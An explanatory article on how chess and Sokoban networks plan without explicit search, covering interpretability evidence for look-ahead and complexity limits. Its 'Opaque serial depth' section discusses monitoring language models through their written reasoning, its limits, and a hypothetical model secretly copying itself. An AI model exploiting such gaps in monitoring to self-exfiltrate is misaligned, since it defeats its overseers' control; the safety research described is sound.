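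The Leela team took DeepMind's results from a chart in the paper, ran only its own networks on puzzles it selected, and played no games. Later tournaments still confirmed the ranking, and the final version of the DeepMind paper states that Leela's networks reach higher ratings without search.

Puzzle accuracy alone cannot establish playing strength, because the two can move in opposite directions. In the Chessformer tournament, the single-pass player solved slightly fewer puzzles than the large DeepMind network but was the stronger player. Miłosz and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained the Leela network directly on puzzle solutions. Its accuracy on 100,000 new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, while its rating fell by 258 points. They attribute the drop to the training positions, which came from a fixed collection instead of the network's own games. All of those positions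 had a winning move, whereas most positions in a real game do not.

Overall accuracy also doesn't show how much worse the networks do on harder puzzles. Monroe and colleagues note that the best networks score close to the maximum on the standard puzzle set, but the Leela network that Miłosz and colleagues started from solved only 60% of puzzles rated 2400 or higher.

### The dispute over the word "grandmaster"

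Panickssery doubted that a Lichess rating of 2895 meant grandmaster strength. FIDE, the international chess federation, awards the grandmaster title, which requires, among other things, a rating of 2500 earned in official over-the-board tournaments. He guessed that Lichess ratings run 200 to 300 points above FIDE ratings for players of equal skill, and possibly more at the top, so 2900 might only just correspond to grandmaster strength. The opponents were also unusual, because Lichess doesn't pair bots with people automatically and everyone who played the network had sought out a bot to challenge. DeepMind had recruited masters to comment on the games, but the paper reported no match against them.

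Two of the DeepMind researchers replied under the post. One wrote that the network had beaten a grandmaster 6-0 in blitz and had lost only 2 of 365 games against people ranging from beginners to grandmasters. The other added that many opponents rated around 1500 were much stronger players using second accounts. Panickssery said this changed his view and added a note at the top of the post. Another commenter, who often plays on Lichess, wrote that most grandmasters have blitz ratings of 2600 to 2800 on the site, which would place the network above them.

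This supports the label fairly well for blitz. An equally strong opponent would lose six games in a row at most once in 64 attempts, and less often if some games end in draws. The two losses overall are harder to interpret without knowing how many of the 365 opponents were strong. DeepMind has not published the grandmaster match, and one of the researchers attributed this partly to legal reasons and masters' reluctance to lose in public. The final version of the paper has a new title without the word "grandmaster", and its text limits the claim to play against humans.

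The label has since been applied to Leela's networks with less support. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses it for BT4, the network that Miłosz and colleagues fine-tuned. The paper's own evidence from play against humans is a 5-0 result against one player rated above 2100. A player rated 2300 would have about a one-in-four chance of the same result against a 2100 opponent, if no games were drawn. The tournaments in which Leela's networks did better than DeepMind's are stronger evidence, but indirect because all the opponents were programs.

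Miłosz and colleagues avoid the word "grandmaster" and call these networks master-strength. They object that online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and that nobody has tested such a network at classical time controls, where players have hours for a game. A commenter on Panickssery's post had asked for this test in 2024, explaining that the result could differ from blitz because a player without search gains nothing from extra time. The large DeepMind network takes about 57 milliseconds to choose a move on one of Google's AI chips, and it would choose the same move if it had ten minutes. A human grandmaster could use those ten minutes to work out the kind of tactical refutation that bots already find. The network may well hold its own at classical time controls, but its blitz results cannot show this.

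## Evidence that the network looks ahead internally

A policy network could play well without any information about what happens after its move. For example, a knight move that attacks two pieces at once is often good, and a network could learn to recognize such moves. But a strong network might also represent the specific moves that will follow and use them to choose its move. Researchers can't tell these possibilities apart from ratings and puzzle scores, so they have examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

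Three different claims are at stake:

- Representation: the activations contain information about a specific future move.
- Look-ahead: the network uses such information to choose its present move. A single line of play is enough.
- Search: the network follows several lines and compares where they lead.

### Puzzles that should require look-ahead

The main evidence comes from *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, in which Erik Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela policy network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. In their running example, Black's king is in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7. White moves a knight to g6 with check. Black must take it with the pawn, which opens the file in front of the king. On the third move, counting each player's turn as a move, White's rook goes from d4 to h4 and gives checkmate. If the rook could not give mate on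 h4, White would simply have lost a knight.

Like Chessformer, this network has a token for each square, so every layer has separate activations for g6 and h4. It scores each move using only the final activations of the square where the piece starts and the square where it lands (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might store future moves in a similar way. If so, information about the mate would be in h4's activations while the network is still choosing the knight move.

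Many puzzles are poor tests of look-ahead because a network can solve them by recognizing a familiar type of move. Jenner and colleagues therefore started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and filtered them using a much weaker Leela network with 390,000 parameters. They discarded a puzzle if the weak network gave more than 10% probability to any of the solver's moves. The strong network had to give each of those moves at least 50%, since otherwise the researchers wouldn't know which line to look for. The weak network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the reply was fairly obvious. About 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%, passed.

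These puzzles are far from typical positions. In 83% of them, compared with 47% before filtering, the first two moves land on the same square, often because the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. In the comments on his LessWrong post about the paper, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms he and his coauthors found seem much less common in random positions.

### Replacing the information on one square

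The first experiment used activation patching, which replaces one of a network's internal values with its value from a different input and measures the effect on the output. The method needs a second position for each puzzle, similar to the original but with a different best move. The change to the position should matter mainly to a player who looks ahead, so that an obvious difference doesn't dominate the result.

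The researchers generated a few hundred altered versions of each position by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. They kept versions where the strong network's probability for the original best move fell below 10% while the weak network's estimate of that move barely dropped. They also rejected changes that made the position much better for the solver, because these often just created another good move, such as capturing a queen. From the remaining versions, they took the one that changed the weak network's output least. In the example, the altered square is h6. A piece there would stand between the rook on h4 and the king on h8, so the rook's move would no longer be mate.

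Leela networks normally receive previous positions along with the current one. Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned theirs to play equally well without the previous positions, so they did not have to invent a history for every board they altered.

They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered position. The rest of the forward pass continued as usual. If the probability of the knight move dropped, the original activations must have held information that the network needed. The researchers measured the drop in log odds, log(p/(1-p)), where p is the probability of the correct move.

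In the early layers, patching h6 had the largest effect, as expected, because the two inputs differ only on that square. In the late layers, patching g6 had the largest effect, also as expected, because the network computes the score of the knight move partly from that square. In the middle layers, h4 became important, although it is the same in both inputs and is not used directly in the final scoring of the knight move. Its activations can differ between the two positions only because earlier layers have passed information to it.

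The same sequence appeared across the dataset. In layer 10, patching the third move's target square lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. For comparison, the researchers took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These effects averaged 0.55, which would reduce 50% to 37%. Taking the largest effect makes this a demanding control.

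The effects vary considerably around the average. In *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner told the interviewer Filan (2024) that the effects are often large where they occur, but some puzzles show none. He and his colleagues could explain many of these exceptions after looking at the positions, though he acknowledged that readers might not find the explanations convincing.

The opponent's reply is harder to study. In the example, the knight and the capturing pawn both land on g6, so patching that square affects information about both moves. In puzzles where the two moves land on different squares, patching the reply's target square had little effect. The network may still consider the reply, because removing information about the opponent's best defense should not make the solver's first move look worse or lower its probability.

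### How information gets from h4 to g6

If the network uses the rook's mate to choose the knight move, information has to travel from h4 to g6 through attention. Each layer has 24 parallel attention heads, and each head computes 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that determine how much information flows from each square to every other.

Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each head separately. Head 12 in layer 12, which they call L12H12, had a much larger average effect than the rest. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight carried information from the target square of the third move to that of the first. The researchers describe this as moving information "backward in time", from a later move to an earlier one.

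To test whether this connection matters, they set only that weight to zero. The log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A drop of 1.5 lowers a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. The network computes about 1.5 million attention weights in a forward pass, so changing one would normally make no difference. The connection's location also fits the patching results, in which h4 matters most around layers 10 and 11, and g6 matters most after layer 12.

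L12H12 is only part of the mechanism. In most puzzles, removing the connection lowered the log odds by less than 1.5. The effects were weaker when the first two moves landed on different squares, and in those puzzles zeroing the other 4,095 weights had a larger effect than removing the connection. The head seems most important when the solver sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it.

Other heads seem to help the network work out what a piece could do after a future move. By inspecting attention tables, the researchers found that, of the network's 360 heads, 22 mainly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 follow bishop moves and 29 follow rook moves. They call these piece-movement heads. In the example, a rook head could carry information from h4 up the file to the king, even though the rook is still on d4.

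Jenner and colleagues tested this by blocking all information that flowed out of the third move's target square through the heads for the piece that would move there, except to the square where that piece starts. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, the network would still be able to register that the rook can go to h4, but not what it would attack from there. They used puzzles whose solutions continue after the third move, so that the network still had consequences to work out. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other types of piece, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect.

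These controls make general damage an unlikely explanation. The important connections are specific to the piece that will move and the square where it will land. The network's value output also depends on them. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the experiments and measured the predicted chance of winning instead of the probability of the correct move.

### Reading the third move from the activations

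The last line of evidence is a probe, a small separate model that learns to extract a particular piece of information from a network's activations. Jenner and colleagues based theirs on the way L12H12 computes its weights. The probe receives the first move's target square, such as g6, and gives every square y a score for how likely it is to be the third move's target:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_1) + c.

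Here h_y is the list of 768 activations for square y, and h_1 is the list for the first move's target. The matrices U and V compress each list to 32 numbers, and training adjusts both matrices and the constant c. A second probe of the same form finds the square where the piece starts. In the example, the correct output is h4 for the first probe and d4 for the second.

The researchers trained the probes on 70% of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. Accuracy was 92% after layer 12. As a control, they trained the same type of probe on a copy of the network with random parameters, and that probe's accuracy was only 15%. Most of the original probe's accuracy therefore depends on something the network learned in training, rather than on the probe finding the third move by itself from the arrangement of pieces.

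A probe can show that the network represents a future move, but not that it uses that representation to choose its next move. Jenner told Filan that he would worry about any claim about the mechanism that relied only on the probe. When the researchers subtracted the pattern the probe had found from the activations, the network often played worse, but other changes to the activations did similar damage. The case for look-ahead therefore rests on the experiments with patching and attention heads. A more direct test would be to replace the representation of one future move with that of another and check whether the network then chooses the matching first move. Jenner said the researchers had no such result.

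Sandmann and colleagues replicated the findings, obtaining a probe accuracy of 90% on solved puzzles. They found similar patterns even on puzzles where the network chooses the wrong move. Researchers have also used probes to find look-ahead in networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

### Longer lines and other types of position

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, using the same network. It sorted puzzles by the squares on which the pieces land, numbering the squares from 1 in the order they first appear and reusing a square's number if it appears again. The knight sacrifice is a 112 puzzle because the knight and the pawn both land on g6 and the rook lands on h4. In a 123 puzzle, all three moves land on different squares.

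This sorting showed that the evidence for look-ahead depends heavily on the type of position. L12H12 matters most in 112 puzzles, and more in those that end in checkmate than in the rest. In 123 puzzles, no single head has a strong effect. Some five-move puzzles depend more on another head, L12H17, which is more active when the line doesn't lead to mate.

Cruz suggested that the importance of a future move depends on how its square relates to the squares of the two moves before it. The letters in the table stand for squares.

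| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching square C |
|---|---|---|
| AAC | The solver moves to A, the opponent captures there, and the solver moves to C | Strong |
| ABC | All three moves land on different squares | Moderate |
| ACC | The solver moves to A, the opponent moves to C, and the solver captures there | Weak |

The same order holds whether C is the target of the third move or the fifth. A double sacrifice, 11223, ends with the pattern AAC, and the fifth move's square has a strong effect there. L12H12 also carries information directly from the fifth move's square to the first move's square in these puzzles. If the network had learned a separate method for every depth, there would be little reason to expect the same head to respond to the same pattern later in the line. However, L12H12 doesn't behave as expected under the rule in 12334 or 12344 puzzles, and Cruz proposed the rule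 after seeing many of the results that support it.

Evidence is much weaker for the seventh move, which is the solver's fourth move and the last move of a mate in four. Patching its square has a small effect, and a probe predicts the move only slightly better than a probe trained on a random network. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is near the limit of the network's look-ahead. His dataset had only 2,200 puzzles of this length, which he had to divide among many patterns.

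Probes can also identify the opponent's second and fourth moves with high accuracy, but patching the squares of those moves has no clear effect when they are separate from the squares of the solver's moves. The evidence therefore shows that the network represents the opponent's replies, but not that it uses those representations.

### Look-ahead or patterns several moves long

The LessWrong user p.b. offered a different explanation, first in comments on Jenner's post and then in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). In p.b.'s view, the network has learned multi-move patterns, which are complicated patterns in the current position that include where pieces will need to go later.

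The knight sacrifice shows how this could work. The network might first learn that a knight move to g6 is promising when the enemy king is on h8, another piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. Further training would add exceptions, because the sacrifice fails if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 to block the check, or if a black knight on g2 guards h4. A network that had learned all these conditions would need information about h4, and damaging that information would make it less likely to choose the knight move, which would produce the same patching result.

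The critic argues that the two explanations differ in how well the network would handle unfamiliar cases. Suppose no training position had contained a bishop able to block this mate. A network that follows the line could still find the block by combining what it learned about bishops and checks, while a network that relies on the pattern would treat this position like any other that fits the pattern and sacrifice the knight.

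The critic looked for such generalization in chess problems collected from Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. People compose these problems to be surprising, so the positions differ from those in ordinary games. Removing problems with unusual rules or more than one winning move left 1,895, of which 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves. The critic then compared the network's policy output with its value output. If the network chooses the right move because it has found the mate, it should also predict a win.

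The network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the problems, but its value output gave little sign that it had found the mates. The predicted chance of winning was about 40% for mates that it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% for mates that it missed. When White was far behind in material, the prediction fell to about zero, even though White had a forced win and the network had chosen the move that starts it. The network also solved long mates more often than short ones, whereas a player who calculates should find long ones harder.

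Jenner replied that these problems are probably too hard to be a fair test. He suggested that in many of them the network picks a natural-looking move that happens to be correct. He had excluded from his own set any puzzle in which the weak network found the solver's moves, so a correct answer was better evidence that the strong network had detected the tactic. The critic's alternative explanation for the result on long mates is that composers of short problems have fewer moves to work with and may put more of the surprise into the first one.

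The low winning chances are harder to dismiss because, although the longest mates in the collection are well beyond the range that Cruz found, the short ones are not. Composed problems usually have several defenses, each with its own refutation, whereas Jenner's puzzles have one obvious reply. The network may therefore be able to follow a forced line but not handle a position that branches. In any case, the results are strong evidence against a general procedure for finding mates. They are weaker evidence against looking ahead in short, forced lines from positions like those in real games, where the value output does depend on the third move's square.

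Jenner also questioned the sharp distinction between patterns and look-ahead. A network could learn the sacrifice only for a king on h8, or for a king in any corner. More generally, it could learn that the pawn on h7 can't safely leave its file, whatever piece lands on g6. Each step makes the pattern more general, and Jenner saw no clear point at which it becomes an algorithm. He placed Leela somewhere between a lookup table and a tree search without any heuristics. The main evidence that Leela is more than a collection of separate patterns is that its attention heads do similar work across many positions.

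The critic accepted that the boundary between calculation and pattern recognition may be blurred, but argued that calculation is still a distinct ability because it can show with near certainty that an entirely new combination works. One proposed experiment would train a network to predict both the best move and whether a position contains a forced mate. The researchers would remove all examples of one tactic from the mate-prediction data but keep them in the move-prediction data. A network that follows its own predicted moves to the end could still recognize the mate, while one that relies on patterns would not have learned to connect that tactic with mate. Jenner expected the network to pass the test if the missing tactic was narrow, but was less sure about a broad one.

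Jenner and the critic agreed on more than the titles of their posts suggest. Jenner thought it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Leela's strength and that most of the network's parameters store knowledge and patterns. The critic conceded that the network might combine patterns with occasional look-ahead. If look-ahead only means using information about a specific future move to choose the present one, the experiments on attention heads are good evidence for it in sharp tactical positions. They don't show that the network can generally calculate unfamiliar lines.

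### Whether the network compares different lines

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles with a single clear solution, so their main results can't show that the network searches by comparing different lines of play. A network might instead look ahead along one promising line and, if that line fails, fall back on a move that is usually safe.

Cruz looked for positions in which the network gave at least 30% probability to each of two first moves, and at least 70% to a particular reply and follow-up in each line. He also excluded mates and lines that shared important squares, which left 609 of about 4 million puzzles.

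Patching the square of one line's third move often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. In positions where both lines contained a 112-type sacrifice, attention head L12H12 carried information back along each line separately. This is good evidence that the network can represent two lines at once and that both affect its output.

This result is weaker evidence that the network compares the two leading moves. The probabilities of all moves add up to 100%, so anything that makes one of the two less likely will tend to make the other more likely. The network could produce the same result by scoring each first move independently, using that move's own follow-up. The effects were also smaller than in puzzles with one line.

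Lin and colleagues found further signs that the newer BT4 network processes candidate moves separately. They broke its computations into simpler components, called features, and identified up to 100 that most affected each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their combined features. The overlap rose to 14% when both moves started from the same square and fell to 1.6% when the network strongly favored one move. In the strongly favored cases, switching off a feature also affected later features for the same move far more than those for the other move.

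The network thus seems to process its candidate moves largely in parallel. Some of this separation between moves probably comes from the network's design, which scores each move from that move's starting and target squares. The overlap figures also do not show how many of the features concern future moves rather than the present position.

The nearest thing to evidence that the network compares outcomes is an unpublished test that Jenner described to Filan. In a few positions, the solver could begin a mating sequence with either of two moves. When the researchers disrupted the information about one of them, the network still predicted a win. When they disrupted both, its evaluation fell by more than the two separate effects combined. A search that takes the better of two lines would behave this way, because one winning line is enough, but so would a network that had learned to recognize either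 mating pattern. The researchers didn't find an easy way to collect many suitable puzzles and never turned the test into a systematic experiment.

Search inside the network therefore remains possible but unproven. Even for a single line of play, nobody knows the order in which the network computes the moves. Jenner told Filan that it might start with the attractive mate on h4 and then find the knight move that prepares it. Or it might work out good follow-ups to each candidate move and use them to evaluate it, which would be much closer to what a conventional engine does.

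## How many steps of computation fit inside a network

Whichever way Leela's network finds its follow-up moves, it has to finish within 15 layers. Each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, so the number of layers limits how many steps a forward pass can do one after another. Within each layer, though, the network updates the activations of all 64 squares at the same time, and attention heads compare every square with every other.

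A minimax search over two moves by each side, with 30 legal moves at every turn, has 810,000 final positions, which a wide enough network could evaluate all at once. Working back up the tree then takes four stages, one for each turn, and each stage finds the largest or smallest of 30 numbers. Comparing the numbers in pairs leaves 15, then 8, 4, 2 and 1, so a stage takes five rounds and the whole tree takes 20. Looking one turn further ahead adds only five rounds but multiplies the number of positions by 30. Width would therefore limit an exhaustive search inside a network long before depth did. Depth is the tighter limit for a single forced line, which involves few positions, but the network may have to work out what the fourth move changed before it can work out the fifth.

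Explicit search gets around both limits by running the network repeatedly. In MCTS, each simulation starts from the visit counts and values from earlier simulations, so a search of 800 simulations amounts to roughly 800 forward passes in sequence.

### A network that learned to plan

Researchers understand learned planning best in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind trained the network by reinforcement learning (*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, 2019). They rewarded it for placing boxes and finishing levels, and gave it no search procedure or built-in model of the rules.

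The network, DRC, is recurrent, meaning it keeps a memory (its hidden state) from one move to the next. The standard version has three layers and runs through them three times before every move, so each move gets nine layers of computation in sequence. It solved 99% of the standard test levels, while the best network with planning machinery built into its design solved 84%. On the hardest levels, a version with nine separate layers solved 80% in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small DRC network solved 94% but took 10 hours.

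Guez and colleagues judged planning only by behavior. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in the hidden state. They trained probes to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the player will next step onto it, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Combined across the grid, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

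To test whether the network uses these routes, Bush and colleagues edited them. They built 200 levels with a short path and a long path to the boxes, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares of the short path, and its pattern for the right direction to the first square of the long path. With this edit in the last layer, the player took the long path and solved the level 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random patterns of similar size. Similar edits to the route of a box worked 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random patterns. Replacing one planned future with another thus made the network carry out the new one, a result Jenner and his colleagues did not have for Leela.

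The levels were simple and made by hand. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, repeated the test on difficult standard levels with a more precise edit. Changing the planned direction of a box changed the player's action accordingly in 49% of cases. In many of the failures, the new push would have left the box stuck. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted any success that did not leave the box stuck, the success rate was 82.5%.

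### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later worked out much of the mechanism from the network's weights. The hidden state consists of 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. The researchers inspected these and identified 59 as path channels. In a channel for "box moves right", for example, a high number on a square means a box on that square will go right.

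The plan grows in four ways:

- The first layers of the network detect boxes, targets and the player, and activate a few squares next to them in the path channels.
- Small sets of weights called extension kernels lengthen these paths. In the channel for moving right, a forward kernel spreads activation from a square to the one on its right, which continues a path that starts at a box. A backward kernel spreads it to the left, which traces a path back from a target. Weaker kernels pass activation to a channel for another direction, so the path turns mainly when it can't go straight on.
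- Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same kernels spread these back along a path that leads nowhere, which erases its last few steps and lets another route develop.
- Where two channels disagree about a square, each reduces the other's activation, and the stronger one wins.

The researchers checked the last of these in a level with two equally good routes for one box. Both routes were active at first, but within two moves the slightly stronger one had suppressed the other. After the researchers deleted the weights between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

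They also tested how much the network relies on path channels by erasing what these channels had stored from earlier moves, which lowered the solve rate by 57.6%. Erasing the stored information in the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The difference is not just due to the number of channels, because erasing the stored information in 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

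Whether this counts as search is less clear. Bush and colleagues thought it resembled a search running forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues could not find predicted values for different plans, so they concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and choose the one with the highest value. The later paper found that routes do compete, but the activations do not measure a route's length. Shorter routes tend to win because they connect a box to a target first. The network therefore considers alternatives, though it seems to choose among them without comparing where each one leads.

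### Extra time before the first move

The kernels extend a path by only a few squares in each pass through the layers. A long route therefore needs more serial steps than a single move provides, so the network has to keep working on it during later moves. If this is right, giving the network extra time before the first move should help.

Giving the network extra steps to compute before it moves improves its play. When Guez and colleagues made the player stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level, the network solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. Taufeeque and colleagues found a gain of 4.7% with six extra steps and a slight decline beyond 16. Bush and colleagues found that the routes in the hidden state predicted the player's later behavior better after each additional run through the layers. The benefit comes largely from avoiding early mistakes. In levels that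 the network solved only with extra time, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too soon when it didn't have that time.

During training, the network also learned a behavior that gives it more time to compute. Near the start of a level, the player sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though each step reduces the reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the planned routes improve about 60% faster during these circles than at comparable moments. Forcing the player to wait for six steps eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. When the researchers replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the player usually still followed its original route.

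In long zigzag corridors, the network solved every level up to 15 by 15 squares but failed from 16 by 16 onward, however long it ran. The later paper suggests that the network's representations of long paths fade. Strengthening the extension kernels by a factor of 1.4 stabilized these representations, and the network then solved a 40 by 40 level.

A searchless chess network cannot gain time in this way, because it carries no activations over from one pass to the next. Planning itself may not require recurrence, since Bush and colleagues also found signs of plans in a Sokoban network without it. But a network without recurrence has to complete its plan in one pass.

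Sokoban also has no opponent to block the player's route, so a plan can be a single path, whereas a chess plan has to work against every good reply. The boxes' destinations are known in advance, so the Sokoban network can work backward from them, while a chess player usually has no particular final position to start from. These experiments show that training alone can produce a planner within a few layers, but they do not show that a network could learn to plan against an opponent in the same way.

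### What complexity theory implies for chess

Complexity theory studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size, so it treats chess as a game on an n by n board, with more pieces as n grows. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that deciding who wins from a given position in this generalized game is EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, where the number of steps can grow as fast as 2 raised to a fixed power of n. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class. Some problems in EXPTIME provably cannot be solved in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of n, so neither can generalized chess. The proof relies on games that can last exponentially long, so it does not cover chess with a fifty-move rule.

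Transformers with a fixed number of layers are much weaker. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarizes several proofs that shallow Boolean circuits can compute anything these transformers can. A Boolean circuit is a network of simple gates that operate on zeros and ones, and its depth is the longest path from input to output. The depth needed is either constant or grows with the logarithm of the input length, depending on the assumptions about numerical precision. The constant-depth circuits belong to a class called TC0, whose circuits have polynomially many gates, including gates that check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are one.

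This means that a single network with fixed weights and one token per square must misjudge some positions on arbitrarily large n × n boards. The number of tokens grows with n² and the computation in attention with n⁴, so the total computation is polynomial. This argument is about total computation, not depth, and it applies equally to AlphaZero with 800 simulations per move, because a fixed number of polynomial passes is still polynomial.

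Depth is the obstacle in problems that can be solved in polynomial time but are hard to split among processors working in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of planning in a Markov decision process, a model in which each action leads to new situations with known probabilities. If widely believed but unproven conjectures hold, no low-depth circuit can solve this problem in general, which suggests that a network of limited depth would have trouble doing much planning in one forward pass.

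The theorems describe how difficulty grows with n, so they set no minimum size or depth for a network that plays perfectly on the ordinary 8-by-8 board. That board has a finite number of positions, so a lookup table could give a correct move for each one in very few serial steps. Shannon's dictionary is such a table, shallow but far too large to build. The theorems do not rule out a compact rule like the one for Nim, either. They also concern perfect play in every position, whereas a rating depends on average results against opponents who make mistakes too. Experiments are therefore needed to find out how well a searchless network can play real chess. In the experiment by Ruoss and colleagues that varied depth, adding layers beyond eight brought little further gain.

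### Opaque serial depth

For language models, the number of serial steps also affects how well people can oversee them. Written reasoning lets a model calculate for much longer than one forward pass, but the calculation has to go through text that people or monitoring programs can read. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind call the longest computation a model can do between such readable points its opaque serial depth.

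Counting the steps means breaking the network into operations on one or two numbers. A neuron with four inputs takes four steps: one to multiply every input by its weight, two to add the results in pairs, and one to apply a nonlinear function. Doubling the number of inputs adds only one step. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the total is at most 4,490 steps for the smallest version analyzed, with 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. Doubling the length of the text that the largest model reads adds only 20 steps. These totals are upper bounds because a more efficient circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps.

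Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, refined the measure at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. Their main contribution is a rule for what counts as readable. The tokens must have received their meaning from pretraining on text or other material that people understand, and later changes to the design must not turn them into a code for something else. Companies can therefore calculate the depth before they train a model. For a standard transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximation

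depth = layers × (4 log₂(width) + log₂(tokens) + 17),

where width is the number of activations per token and both logarithms are rounded up. The Leela network in Jenner's experiments has 15 layers, 768 activations per square and 64 squares, so the formula gives 15 × (40 + 6 + 17), or about 945 steps. This is only a rough figure, because Leela's attention is not quite standard. If the same network guided 800 simulations one after another, the total would be about 756,000. The result is not directly comparable with the Gemma figures, because the two groups allow different elementary operations.

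Redwood Research found no open model with written reasoning that had an opaque depth above 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Other designs could increase it abruptly. In one called COCONUT, the model feeds its final activations back into its first layer instead of writing a word, so 1,000 such steps would multiply the depth by 1,000. Redwood Research worries about greater depth because some harmful projects, such as secretly setting up an unauthorized copy of a model, would probably require a long process of developing and revising a plan, much of which a shallow model would have to do in writing. The organization notes that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than earlier OpenAI models. The cause is unclear, but it may be greater depth.

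Low depth is a limited safeguard because it does not guarantee that a model's written reasoning is honest, or even legible. Redwood Research's measure ignores whether the text becomes garbled during training, since nobody can know that in advance. A shallow model could also produce the results of long reasoning on a familiar kind of task without writing any of it down. DeepMind's chess network reproduces much of the result of a Stockfish search in 16 layers because the long computation took place before the network was trained. Redwood Research likewise counts no extra depth when a language model learns to do in one pass what used to take several written steps. The argument for reading a model's text is stronger for plans that the model has to work out afresh.

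### What language models solve without written reasoning

Depth limits how many steps of computation a model can do in sequence, but the model may use fewer. *Beyond Chains of Thought* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2025) measured how much reasoning language models do before their first word. Each of its 4,000 test items combined a reasoning problem with an unrelated question. For example, the model had to answer the question in German if 4 + 7 is greater than 2 + 5, and in English if it is smaller. The model's solution determined the language of its reply, starting with the first word, so it could not reason in text first. The correct language was never English, the language of the prompt.

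GPT-4.5 scored highest of 18 models, at about 75%, followed by Grok-2 at 67%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 22%. The problems covered eight areas, from arithmetic to beliefs about what other people think, and most required only a few steps.

These scores mix reasoning with a willingness to switch languages. Without solving anything, a model could get 100% by always switching or 0% by always replying in English. Hagendorff and Fabi therefore ran a smaller version in which English was correct. The models averaged 86.5%, which the researchers regard as evidence against shortcuts. This rules out a habit of always switching, but a model with a strong preference for English would also do well on this version. In another test, with increasingly large sums, GPT-4.5 averaged 95% and declined by only 6%, while Qwen2.5-72B declined by 66%. Hagendorff and Fabi acknowledge that they cannot tell when a model falls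 back on rules of thumb.

Math problems avoid the complication of switching languages. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, solved 45% of about 900 fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer at once, and 91% when it could reason in writing first. Its score without written reasoning rose to 51% when the prompt repeated the problem several times. Putting the numbers from 1 to 300 after the problem had the same effect, although they contain no information about the problem. With the repeated prompt, the model solved about half of the problems it estimated would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes.

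The likely explanation is that extra tokens let the model do more computation in parallel. They don't add depth, because the number of layers between the problem and the answer stays the same. Similarly, running a chess value network once for each legal move multiplies the computation by the number of moves but adds almost no serial steps, since all the passes can run at the same time.

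## What explicit search still adds

The most direct way to measure what a network loses by playing without search is to add search to the same network, since any gain in strength then comes from the search. For the final version of their paper, Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament in which the AlphaZero and Leela networks each played by policy, by value and with MCTS at 400 simulations per move.

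| Network | Measure | Policy | Value | MCTS, 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Elo | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero | Puzzles solved | 56.1% | 82.0% | 95.6% |
| Leela | Elo | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |
| Leela | Puzzles solved | 88.6% | 95.9% | 99.6% |

Search put Leela 440 rating points ahead of its own value player, so the value player would score about 7% against it. A value player already runs the network about 30 times per move, so the search uses only about 13 times as much computation. The gain depends on the opponents. Against bots on Lichess, the same search added 302 points over the value player.

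A better network can largely make up for the lack of search, at least against an older program. Leela's value player, without search, is only 52 points behind AlphaZero with search. But search still adds almost as much to Leela as to AlphaZero (440 points against 478), so the better network has not made search much less useful.

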